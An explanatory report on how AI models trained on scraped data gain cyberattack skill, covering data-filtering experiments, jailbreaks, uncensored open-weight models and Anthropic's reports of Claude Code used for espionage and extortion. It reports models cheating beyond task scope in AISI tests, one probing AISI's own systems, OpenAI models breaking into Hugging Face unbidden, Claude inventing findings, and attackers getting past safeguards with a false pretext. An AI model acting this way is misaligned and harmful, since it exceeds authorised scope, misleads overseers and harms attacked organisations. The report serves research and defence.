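# AI Models Trained on Scraped Data as Tools for Cyberattack: Misuse, Overreach and How to Tell Them Apart

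## How a model trained on scraped text becomes able to attack computers

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, including computer code. Developers first train it on a scraped corpus, a very large collection of text and code copied automatically from public websites, and then train it further for particular kinds of work. These models can now find weaknesses in real software and write exploits, programs that use a weakness to break in. Software companies use this ability to repair their products, while criminals and groups working for governments have used it to attack. In 2026, models also attacked people and organisations outside the tests they were undergoing, although the testers did not want this.

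Scraping partly explains how a model becomes able to attack computers. The web is full of hacking instructions, and a model trained on the web learns from them. But later steps between scraping and an attack also add to the model's skill.

### From web pages to a working agent

A model starts as a structure filled with more or less random numbers, called weights. The first stage of training, pretraining, repeatedly adjusts these weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) gives the example of the Gettysburg Address, where the most likely word after "four score and seven" is "years". With enough text, pretraining leaves a large fraction of recorded human knowledge in the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, the process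 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the training examples come from across the internet.

Computer security is a small share of that material, but still a large amount of text. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) measured it in *RedSage* while building a model for security work. They trained a small program to pick out the cybersecurity pages in FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned-up web pages containing about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The program flagged about 125 million documents, or 89.8 billion tokens, which is less than one per cent of the total. The count is rough because it includes duplicates and pages flagged by mistake.

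Security text on the web includes public vulnerability reports, which list known flaws, the products they affect and how serious they are. It also includes write-ups in which testers explain how an exploit worked, as well as tutorials and manuals for the standard tools. Ordinary code is far more plentiful and probably matters at least as much, because finding a flaw requires reading code and an exploit is itself a program.

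After pretraining, a model can only continue text. To make it useful, developers train it further, first on examples of the work they want and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Programming suits reinforcement learning well because a computer can check whether code passes its tests. On long tasks, models earn more reward if they run something, read the error message and try another way. A computer can also check hacking exercises, and some developers train models on them directly. Real records of long attacks are scarce, so researchers have begun to create synthetic ones. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), agents trained on these synthetic records do better on several sets of hacking exercises.

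Results also depend on how much computing the operator pays for while the model runs. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, their reasoning before an action or answer, and a bigger budget lets them reason and retry for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous skills, measures the difficulty of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need. It found that raising the limit on tokens meaningfully raised its estimates of how hard a task a model could complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task leading models finish with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate of the doubling time was eight months. The next models exceeded even the 4.7-month trend.

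The last step is giving the model tools. A model on its own only produces text, so it cannot act on a computer. Developers put a second program around it, called a wrapper, which sends the model a request and a list of available tools. If the model's output names a tool in the right format, the wrapper runs that tool and sends the result back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. Rescorla gives the example of an assistant that books meetings, using one tool to look up when people are free and another to send the invitation. If the tools are instead a command line and an internet connection, the same loop can act on somebody's server. A model that uses tools to work through many steps by itself is called an agent. A chatbot's error is text for a person to read, but an agent's error may be a command that the wrapper runs.

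### How much of the skill comes from scraping

All of a model's hacking skill comes from its training corpus in the trivial sense that there would be no model without one. A more useful question is whether a model trained without hacking material would lack that skill, or would still gain most of it from general ability at code and reasoning.

Two leading developers have described different routes to the same skill. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. OpenAI, by contrast, described GPT‑5.3‑Codex as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026). The model solved 77.6% of OpenAI's hacking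 exercises, against 67.4% for its predecessor, but the two differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the vulnerability training.

Smaller research models allow a cleaner comparison, because the same base model exists with and without the extra training. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) took two open, already pretrained Qwen models and trained them further on security text that another model had written from a small collection of expert-checked documents. Average accuracy on security benchmarks rose by 13.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. Suryanto and colleagues used a similar base model and a different mix of data, and gained up to 5.59 points. Training after the initial pass over web text therefore makes a measurable difference. However, these benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions about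 security, and answering them is very different from breaking into a system. Because the expert-checked documents were also largely public (flaw databases, attack catalogues, vendors' manuals), *MiST* is better evidence that choosing and rewriting public text helps than that models can do without it.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a model which finds a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, cannot be repeating its training corpus, since nobody had written the flaw down. That is true of the particular flaw, but it leaves open whether the model could have found it without training on thousands of reports of similar flaws. Experiments that filter training data try to settle this by training a model without the security text and then testing it. Until they do, the claim that scraping made these models dangerous still needs testing. On the evidence so far, the scraped corpus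 is one source of the skill among several.

### The same flaw, for repair or for attack

Suppose a web shop lets customers view their invoices, but the programmer forgot to make the server check that each invoice belongs to the person requesting it. A defender reads the code looking for the missing check so they can add it, while an attacker looks for it so they can read other people's invoices. Their work is the same until they find the flaw, so a model that is good at this work can help either of them. A skill that serves both defence and attack is called a dual-use capability. Misuse capability is the attacking side of it, meaning what the model could do for a person who wants to cause harm, whether or not anyone has asked.

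Requests from attackers and defenders often look the same too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to fix the code or from someone who shouldn't have it. AI developers who block every such request also hinder people fixing vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this problem as the central policy dilemma in this area.

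Developers try to separate the cases with two main safeguards. They train the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that block requests or outputs they judge dangerous. Users can sometimes defeat both with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They don't need a jailbreak for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It has no classifiers unless the user installs them, and further training can remove its refusals. *Public Safety*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a 2023 experiment in which such training removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while preserving its performance.

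The phrase "got past security measures" is therefore ambiguous, and news reports tend to confuse its two meanings. It can mean that a user got past the model's safeguards, which is called a jailbreak. This is evidence about the safeguards, but no outside computer has been harmed yet, and the model may be too weak for the attack the user had in mind. The phrase can also mean that the model got past the security of a computer system, for example by guessing a password or exploiting a flaw. This is evidence about the model's capability and the victim's defences, and it can happen without a jailbreak if the operator had permission to run the model without its classifiers.

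### Why testers turn the safeguards off

Most of what is known about misuse capability comes from tests. The standard test is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model must retrieve a planted piece of secret data, the flag. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the flag is a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment, and the model must find it by working out what a program does or by exploiting weaknesses. Larger versions use a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real organisation's. Each task has a scope, which is the set of systems the agent is authorised to touch and actions it is authorised to take. Testers usually run the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems.

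If the safeguards stay on during such a test and the model refuses, the testers don't learn whether it could have done the task, and an attacker with a new jailbreak or stolen weights would find out before they did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind first tests a model without protections to see whether it has the dangerous skill, adds protections if it does, and then tries to break them. AISI has developers' classifiers disabled for the same reason. In the cyber test described in its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI also gave agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, ran their search for zero-days in containers cut off from the internet.

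A score from a test like this estimates what an attacker could do with the model if its safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to fail. The estimate can also be too high or too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. It adds that skill at attacking programs whose source code is visible does not reliably carry over to systems whose code is hidden. The estimate will be too low if testers allow too little computing or set the model up badly.

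### Four questions for every case

Incidents can be sorted by whether anyone meant harm. Rescorla draws roughly this distinction, using "safety" for cases in which no party is malicious and "security" for cases in which at least one is. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that some dangers, such as AI unsettling nuclear deterrence, are neither misuse nor accident. For cyberattacks by agents, the more pressing problem is that the "accident" category combines two quite different kinds of incident.

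Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment. A mistake is harm that the AI system did not know its outputs would cause, while misalignment is harm that it causes knowingly, against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" here includes acting on a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and does not require the model to hide anything. No person wanted the harm in either case, but the remedies differ. Better testing and more capable models help with mistakes but would do little about an agent that recognises a limit and crosses it.

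AISI searched its hacking tests for cheating, which it defines as actions outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules, and found attempts by every model it examined. In some runs, the model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. In many others, the chain of thought did not mention cheating. When AISI asked afterwards, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some called it permitted, which may have been a real misunderstanding. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. Evaluators therefore need to measure a model's propensity, how often it takes an action when it has the chance, separately from its ability to take that action.

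So each case needs four questions, and the answer to one does not give the answer to the next.

1. What did the people involved want? This covers the person who gave the instructions and whoever set up the run. (Courts have their own tests for intent, which are narrower.)
2. What had the operators authorised? A vague or missing rule counts here, and so does a rule that the model never received.
3. What did the model appear to recognise? The evidence is its written reasoning, its answers afterwards and its behaviour when testers change the situation, and all of it is imperfect.
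4. What did the attack actually achieve? An attempt shows propensity. A successful break-in also shows capability, and a person who wanted the same result might get it by asking, if the safeguards let the request through.

A case is deliberate misuse if a person intended the harm and used a model to carry it out. It is accidental overreach if the model went beyond what its operators authorised and no person wanted that. "Accidental" refers only to the people's intentions, so the model may still have recognised the limit.

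One of the runs that AISI reports shows how the answers to these questions can differ. The testers had misconfigured a task so that it had no solution. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service, tried from there to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The testers wanted a measurement and had authorised an attack on a simulated target, but not on the evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, though AISI thinks it could have worked against less carefully built systems. The third question is hard to answer because an agent that tries every system it can reach can leave the same list of commands as one that recognises a system is off limits and tries it anyway.

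## WormGPT and the experiments that filter training data

If models learn to hack from text about hacking, training on more of it should make them better at attacks, and removing it should make them worse. Criminals have sold chatbots they said were trained on malware, and researchers have trained models on data with dangerous material removed. The researchers' evidence is much better because they trained matched pairs of models and measured the difference. However, most of them removed text about biology or medicine, and the results may not be the same for hacking.

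### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT went on sale on hacking forums in July 2023 as an "uncensored" alternative to mainstream chatbots, for tens to hundreds of euros a month. According to Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021 after training it on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text that included web pages, books, scientific papers, code from GitHub and programmers' questions and answers. GPT-J could therefore already write simple programs, and its training data presumably included a good deal about security.

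WormGPT's seller claimed to have trained GPT-J further on confidential data, with an emphasis on malware. The data allegedly included malware code, exploit write-ups and templates for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). Outsiders had no evidence of this training beyond the seller's claims, but researchers who used the tool could confirm that it wrote fluent, persuasive phishing messages.

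Even that doesn't show that the malware data mattered. GPT-J was released without training to refuse requests, so a user could have asked it for a phishing email directly. To measure the data's effect, someone would need to give WormGPT and plain GPT-J the same tasks, and Unit 42 reports no such comparison.

The seller shut WormGPT down that summer, citing bad publicity, but others took over the name. Sales of "WormGPT 4" began around September 2025, at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Its developers won't say whether they trained their own model or rely on jailbreaks. When Unit 42 tried it, it produced a working script for locking a victim's files and a ransom note. KawaiiGPT, which appeared in July 2025, is free and writes somewhat simpler code. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks reported in 2025 that two other tools using the WormGPT name ran on existing models,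 xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. Some products of this kind don't exist. When researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, tried to get access to one called FraudGPT, the seller gave them a login that didn't work and then asked for cryptocurrency to get around the problem.

A few models with extra training in cyberattack are public, so researchers can at least test those. Cisco Talos lists one, WhiteRabbitNeo, as popular among cybercriminals. Its makers, who also market it for defence, now call it DeepHat and say they trained it on more than a million questions and answers. Suryanto and colleagues gave the seven-billion-parameter version a multiple-choice test of offensive skills, and it got 85.1% right. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, got 86.2%. On this test, a criminal would have done no worse with the general-purpose model, though DeepHat's extra training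 may still have helped it, since the two have different base models.

Suryanto and colleagues also ran the cleaner experiment on their own model, starting from the base version of Qwen3-8B. Adding 11.7 billion tokens of security pages from the web raised its average score on established security benchmarks from 80.8% to 82.7%. A much smaller hand-picked collection alone raised it to 84.5%, and the two together raised it to 84.6%. On the offensive-skills test, using both raised the score only from 88.2% to 88.7%.

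The base model had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens, which presumably included much of the public web's security writing. Security text could therefore matter a lot even if adding more of it changes little. Measuring the effect of the security text already in the training data requires training a model without it.

### Removing safeguards adds no skill

WormGPT's customers were probably paying for the lack of refusals more than for any special knowledge. Open-weight models offer that for free. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained further specifically to disable the safeguards. Further training can weaken safeguards even when the text is harmless. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When OpenAI found in April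 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it returned users to the previous version. It could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

The security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys spent 293 days looking for computers that had been left running Ollama open to the internet. Ollama is a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, and outsiders can't normally reach it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such machines in 130 countries, about 23,000 of which formed a persistent core that produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the machines advertised that their models could use tools. At least 201 ran a standard "uncensored" template, whose standing instructions explicitly remove the model's safeguards.

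The true number is higher than 201, because the researchers could read the standing instructions on only some machines. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, they could see the instructions for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That larger group includes hate speech, scams and violent content as well as hacking. Both figures measure how people had set up their models, not how many attacks took place.

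An "uncensored" template, or further training against refusals, lets a user reach whatever hacking skill a model already has but doesn't add to it. It would therefore be useful if models, particularly open-weight ones, never learned that skill.

### How a training filter works

Developers filter training data before pretraining. They decide what counts as dangerous, usually by collecting example documents. They then run a program that scores every document in the corpus, remove those that score above some threshold, and train a model from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they train a second model in the same way on the unfiltered corpus. A low threshold removes more of the dangerous text but also a lot of harmless text on related subjects.

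O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published the most thorough public experiment of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but lacked the parts most relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract a list of terms from 24,453 documents on those parts. They then searched the training data for the terms and approved every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the corpus. In the strict version of the filter, they discarded everything else. In a milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The checking took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

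The researchers trained every model, filtered or not, with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design and on 550 billion tokens, so that only the text differed. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, where chance is 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

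O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the filtered knowledge through further training. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Training them on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid a rival safeguard. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and each attempt took them about 17 hours on two specialised chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting the text than the computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make.

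EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, explains that filtering training data also helps against jailbreaks, because a model that never refuses is still of little use on a subject it knows nothing about.

The protection fails, however, if somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The rival safeguard, circuit breaking, did block these answers. It uses further training to scramble a model's internal processing of a subject. But no defence the team tried, alone or in combination, stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and put the abstract in the prompt.

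The researchers add that a person who can find the abstract could read it themselves, so the model wouldn't help much. That is a fair reply for a model that answers questions, but it works less well for an agent, which can find a tutorial and then carry out the steps, including for someone who couldn't have followed them.

### Other filtering experiments

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, and they report the drop as a 33% reduction in the margin above chance. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model was only a little better than chance,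 so the experiment can't show how a filter would affect a model with real expertise.

Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to tell in advance whether a filter will work. Their most accurate detector on made-up test documents was a large model instructed to look for dangerous content. When they added it as a second check on the real corpus, scores on the weapons test rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the made-up documents. OpenAI's gpt-oss may be another example, since Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found filtering ineffective in that case. Developers rarely publish how they filtered or how much they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering itself failed or only that version of it.

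In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered more finely, cutting individual tokens rather than whole documents to remove medical knowledge while trying to keep biology. After full training, their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, and its scores in other subjects did not noticeably drop. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because larger models might have been able to piece together what the filter had removed.

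Some newer results are less encouraging about how long the effect of filtering lasts. In *DETER* (2026), published in November, researchers again filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about one billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When the researchers also actively trained the model against the subject, it needed about 2.1 million tokens, which is still a tiny amount.

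This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose models held out for 300 million tokens. Model size may explain part of the difference, but what each study measured probably matters more. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while answering a question about a particular virus requires a specific fact. If that is right, filters are much better at keeping facts from a model than at preventing general familiarity with a subject, which matters a good deal for hacking.

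### Does the result carry over to hacking?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changing pretraining data as an effective way to limit a model's knowledge of how to create cyber and biological attacks. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this works for cyberattacks, because offensive hacking is so closely intertwined with defensive security. The experiments so far support their caution.

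O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering will remove precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but not broad tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category. The details of a particular flaw, or the options of a particular attack tool, are precise facts from a limited set of pages. Noticing that a program doesn't check who is requesting an invoice mostly requires an understanding of programs, which a model can learn from ordinary code.

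One commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *on excluding dangerous information from training*, argues that developers could filter out most writing on offensive security because it is irrelevant to safe programming. Material on common kinds of vulnerability should probably stay in, since writing safe code requires knowing them. This is plausible, and such a filter might well make a model worse at the later stages of an attack. But the material left in is what a model needs to find flaws. Removing that too would weaken the model as a coding product, which developers care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, uses coding as its example of this trade-off.

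Security knowledge is also scattered across bug reports, code comments and discussions between programmers. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. A filter that drops whole documents would either miss such fragments of security knowledge or discard a lot of useful programming text with them. Removing individual tokens might help, but nobody in these studies tried it on security knowledge.

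Restoring what a filter removed would also be easier for hacking than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues base much of their hope on the difficulty of collecting good text on biological weapons, but hacking tutorials are free and plentiful. An attacker could train an open-weight model on them, or let an agent look things up as it works.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, came closest to a direct test. They removed cybersecurity as one of four subjects, along with virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models of up to five billion parameters. Importantly, they kept ordinary code in the corpus. They measured the result with a compute ratio:

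compute ratio = (training after which the unfiltered model predicts a subject's text as well as the filtered model does) ÷ (the unfiltered model's full training)

A ratio of 1 means that filtering made no difference, and a ratio of 0 would mean that the filtered model had learned nothing about the subject. As the models grew, the ratio fell for the removed subjects but stayed close to 1 for general text.

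The main results measure how well the models predict text, averaged over the removed subjects. None of the models had to find a flaw or retrieve a flag, so the experiments did not test hacking directly. The filtering also left security text in the corpus if the educational web pages contained any. In the run with 800 million parameters, the filter removed 40 million tokens of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, but 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages remained. If half a per cent of those were about security, roughly the share that Suryanto and colleagues found in the larger collection the pages come from, the filtered model was trained on more security text than the filter removed.

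Roland and colleagues list two limits of their work that apply strongly to hacking. If a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. They also don't know how later training would affect the separation. During reinforcement learning, a model might learn by practice what the filter kept it from reading. Anthropic credits general improvements for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill, which supports this possibility but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic did not say that it had withheld security text from that model.

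A decisive experiment would train two large models, one on all the data and one with the security text removed but the ordinary code kept, then turn both into agents and give them the same capture-the-flag tasks. None of these studies did this, probably because of the cost. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous skills. Two models that a small team could afford to train from scratch would probably both fail at hacking, so comparing them would not reveal the filter's effect. Until someone runs the larger experiment, the best guess is that a filter would remove specific techniques but leave much of the ability to find flaws in code.

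Some researchers would rather confine the knowledge than delete it. Roland and colleagues trained models to store what they learned about each sensitive subject in its own small extra module. A developer could then switch the security module off for the public and leave it on for vetted defenders. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method, which reserves some of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject so that developers can erase them later.

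Both projects aimed to cope with incomplete labelling, which is unavoidable with security text. When Roland and colleagues left half the corpus unlabelled, ordinary filtering lowered the compute ratio for the removed subjects only to 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the modules. The result is promising, but these models had only 400 million parameters. The modules also have the same problem with overlapping skills as a filter does. If finding flaws depends mostly on understanding code, much of that skill will end up in the part of the model that everyone gets.

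### Passwords and keys in scraped text

A scraped corpus can also contain passwords and access keys, which are more immediately useful to an attacker than a tutorial. Programmers sometimes publish them by accident, typically by leaving them in a web page's code, and scrapers collect them with everything else. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, searched the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use for training. It searched 2.67 billion pages and found 11,908 keys and passwords that still worked. Many appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared about 57,000 times.

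This shows that working secrets are in the raw material, but not that a model can produce them. Developers clean and deduplicate the archive before training, and a model reproduces only a small part of its corpus word for word. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers estimated in 2022 that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, meaning it would continue a passage exactly when given the words before it. Larger models memorised more, and passages that appeared many times in the training data were more likely to be memorised. A model is therefore much more likely to reproduce a key that appears 57,000 times than one that appears once. Even if it does reproduce a key, the owner may have cancelled it in the months between the copying and the model's release.

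An agent with internet access can find a key on a public page while it works and use it minutes later, even if the key appears only once and the model never memorised it. OpenAI's models used exposed credentials in this way when they broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. SentinelLABS also warns that if a company connects an unprotected model to its internal files, a stranger may be able to get the keys in them by asking the model.

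Cleaning the training corpus reduces the risk that a model has memorised a secret, but it doesn't protect a key that is on a public page today. Only the owner can fix that, by cancelling the key. An investigator can usually tell from the record of an agent's actions whether the agent found the key or the model had memorised it. If the agent opened a page or file containing the key before using it, the key most likely came from there. If the key appears in the agent's commands but nowhere earlier in the record, memorisation is a serious possibility, and the training corpus is the next place to look.

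## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

The clearest case of deliberate misuse so far involved a mainstream commercial model with its safeguards on, unlike WormGPT, which was sold without safeguards. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and described it as sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, gives the fullest account of the campaign.

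### How the operation worked

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four. The confirmed victims included technology companies and government agencies, but Anthropic did not name them.

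The operators wrote a program that gave tasks to several copies of Claude, stored the results and moved the attack from one stage to the next. For the hacking itself they relied mostly on free, open-source tools that professional security testers use. Anthropic describes six stages:

1. A person chose a target. The operators also had to get Claude to cooperate, which they did by misrepresenting their purpose.
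2. Claude surveyed the target's systems, often working on several targets at once.
3. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether it would work. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack.
4. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on further systems. A person reviewed what it had collected and authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
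5. Claude searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. A person decided what to take away.
6. Claude kept written records throughout, so that the operators could resume after a break. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, which no person could have kept up. Anthropic reports that Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude spent another two to six hours extracting a database, which took five to twenty minutes of human work. People therefore accounted for roughly 1% to 14% of the time spent in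 these two examples.

But in those few minutes, people decided whether to attack, which stolen credentials to use and what data to keep. Anthropic's phrase "largely executed without human intervention" is therefore a fair description of how the work was done, but it is misleading about who was in charge.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Investigators face the same problem, because a record in which Claude reports a successful break-in doesn't prove that one happened. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions it counted, but doesn't explain how.

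### How we know that people wanted it

The choice of targets is one sign of human intent. An agent that strays from a programming job might attack a system in its way, but it would be unlikely to work through chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. In this case, people entered the targets themselves.

The operators' approvals are stronger evidence that they intended the attack. Someone who had given an agent a harmless task would presumably stop it on learning that it was about to break into a stranger's network. These operators read Claude's findings and told it to go ahead, and they did so again after it had stolen credentials and after it had found data worth taking.

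The false pretext suggests that the operators expected an honest request to fail. The pretext alone proves little about their intent, since curious users and people testing a model's safeguards also lie to models. But the group also had Claude sort stolen material by intelligence value and kept its access for later use, which removes most of the doubt.

Anthropic said the group was working for China but published no grounds for that attribution, so outsiders can't assess it. The evidence that somebody wanted the break-ins would be equally strong if the operators had been ordinary criminals.

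Most of this evidence was visible only to Anthropic:

| Evidence of intent | What Anthropic could see | What a victim could see |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | All the targets that the group gave to Claude | The attack on its own systems |
| Repeated direction | Each instruction and approval | At most, pauses between stages |
| False pretext | What the operators told Claude | Nothing |
| Collection of intelligence | How Claude sorted the data | Which data left, if it kept good logs |

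A victim with good logs would find scans, logins with stolen credentials, perhaps a new hidden account, and data leaving the network. The speed might suggest a machine, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had intended the break-in. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone intending it, and they also used exposed credentials.

Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it knew much less about what happened to the stolen data. A provider may also be wrong about who is using an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacker's requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners, and in such a case the provider can tell what someone wanted without knowing who it was.

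A deliberate attack can also lack human approvals. The same report describes a Russian espionage group that set up scheduled jobs to renew stolen access and copy files from victims' cloud storage, with no person involved once they were running. The group's intent lay in setting up the jobs, so an investigator who looks only at the hours around a theft could easily mistake one for an agent acting on its own.

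### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some called the report "made up". The experts in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the model's independence and played down the role of people.

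Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop in response that the company had shared indicators with technology firms. Sharing them may well have helped those firms, but it doesn't help anyone else judge the report. Beaumont is right that the public evidence was thin, and readers have to take the number of intrusions, the 80 to 90% figure and the Chinese connection on trust.

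Anthropic seems unlikely to have fabricated the account, though. It admitted that spies had got past its safeguards, and it volunteered that the model had invented results. It did have something to gain, since it sells AI and used the report to urge security teams to adopt it for defence.

The criticism that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques is weaker, because Anthropic had said the same. It claimed that a model could run ordinary tools against many targets at once with little human labour. If that is true, attacks become cheaper but no harder to detect. Most of the 30 or so targets were apparently not breached.

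Anthropic's September 2026 report gives outsiders more evidence to examine. It lists indicators for several cases, and WDBO, an American news station, reported that it also includes snippets of malicious code and of the attackers' prompts. In one case, Anthropic describes how the Russian group delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had covered in its own report in July. That outside support is a reason to take Anthropic's investigators seriously in general, but it doesn't confirm anything about GTG-1002.

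### An extortion campaign with the same tool

Three months before it disclosed the espionage campaign, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code for extortion. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), this attacker, GTG-2002, may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking them as extortionists often do, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

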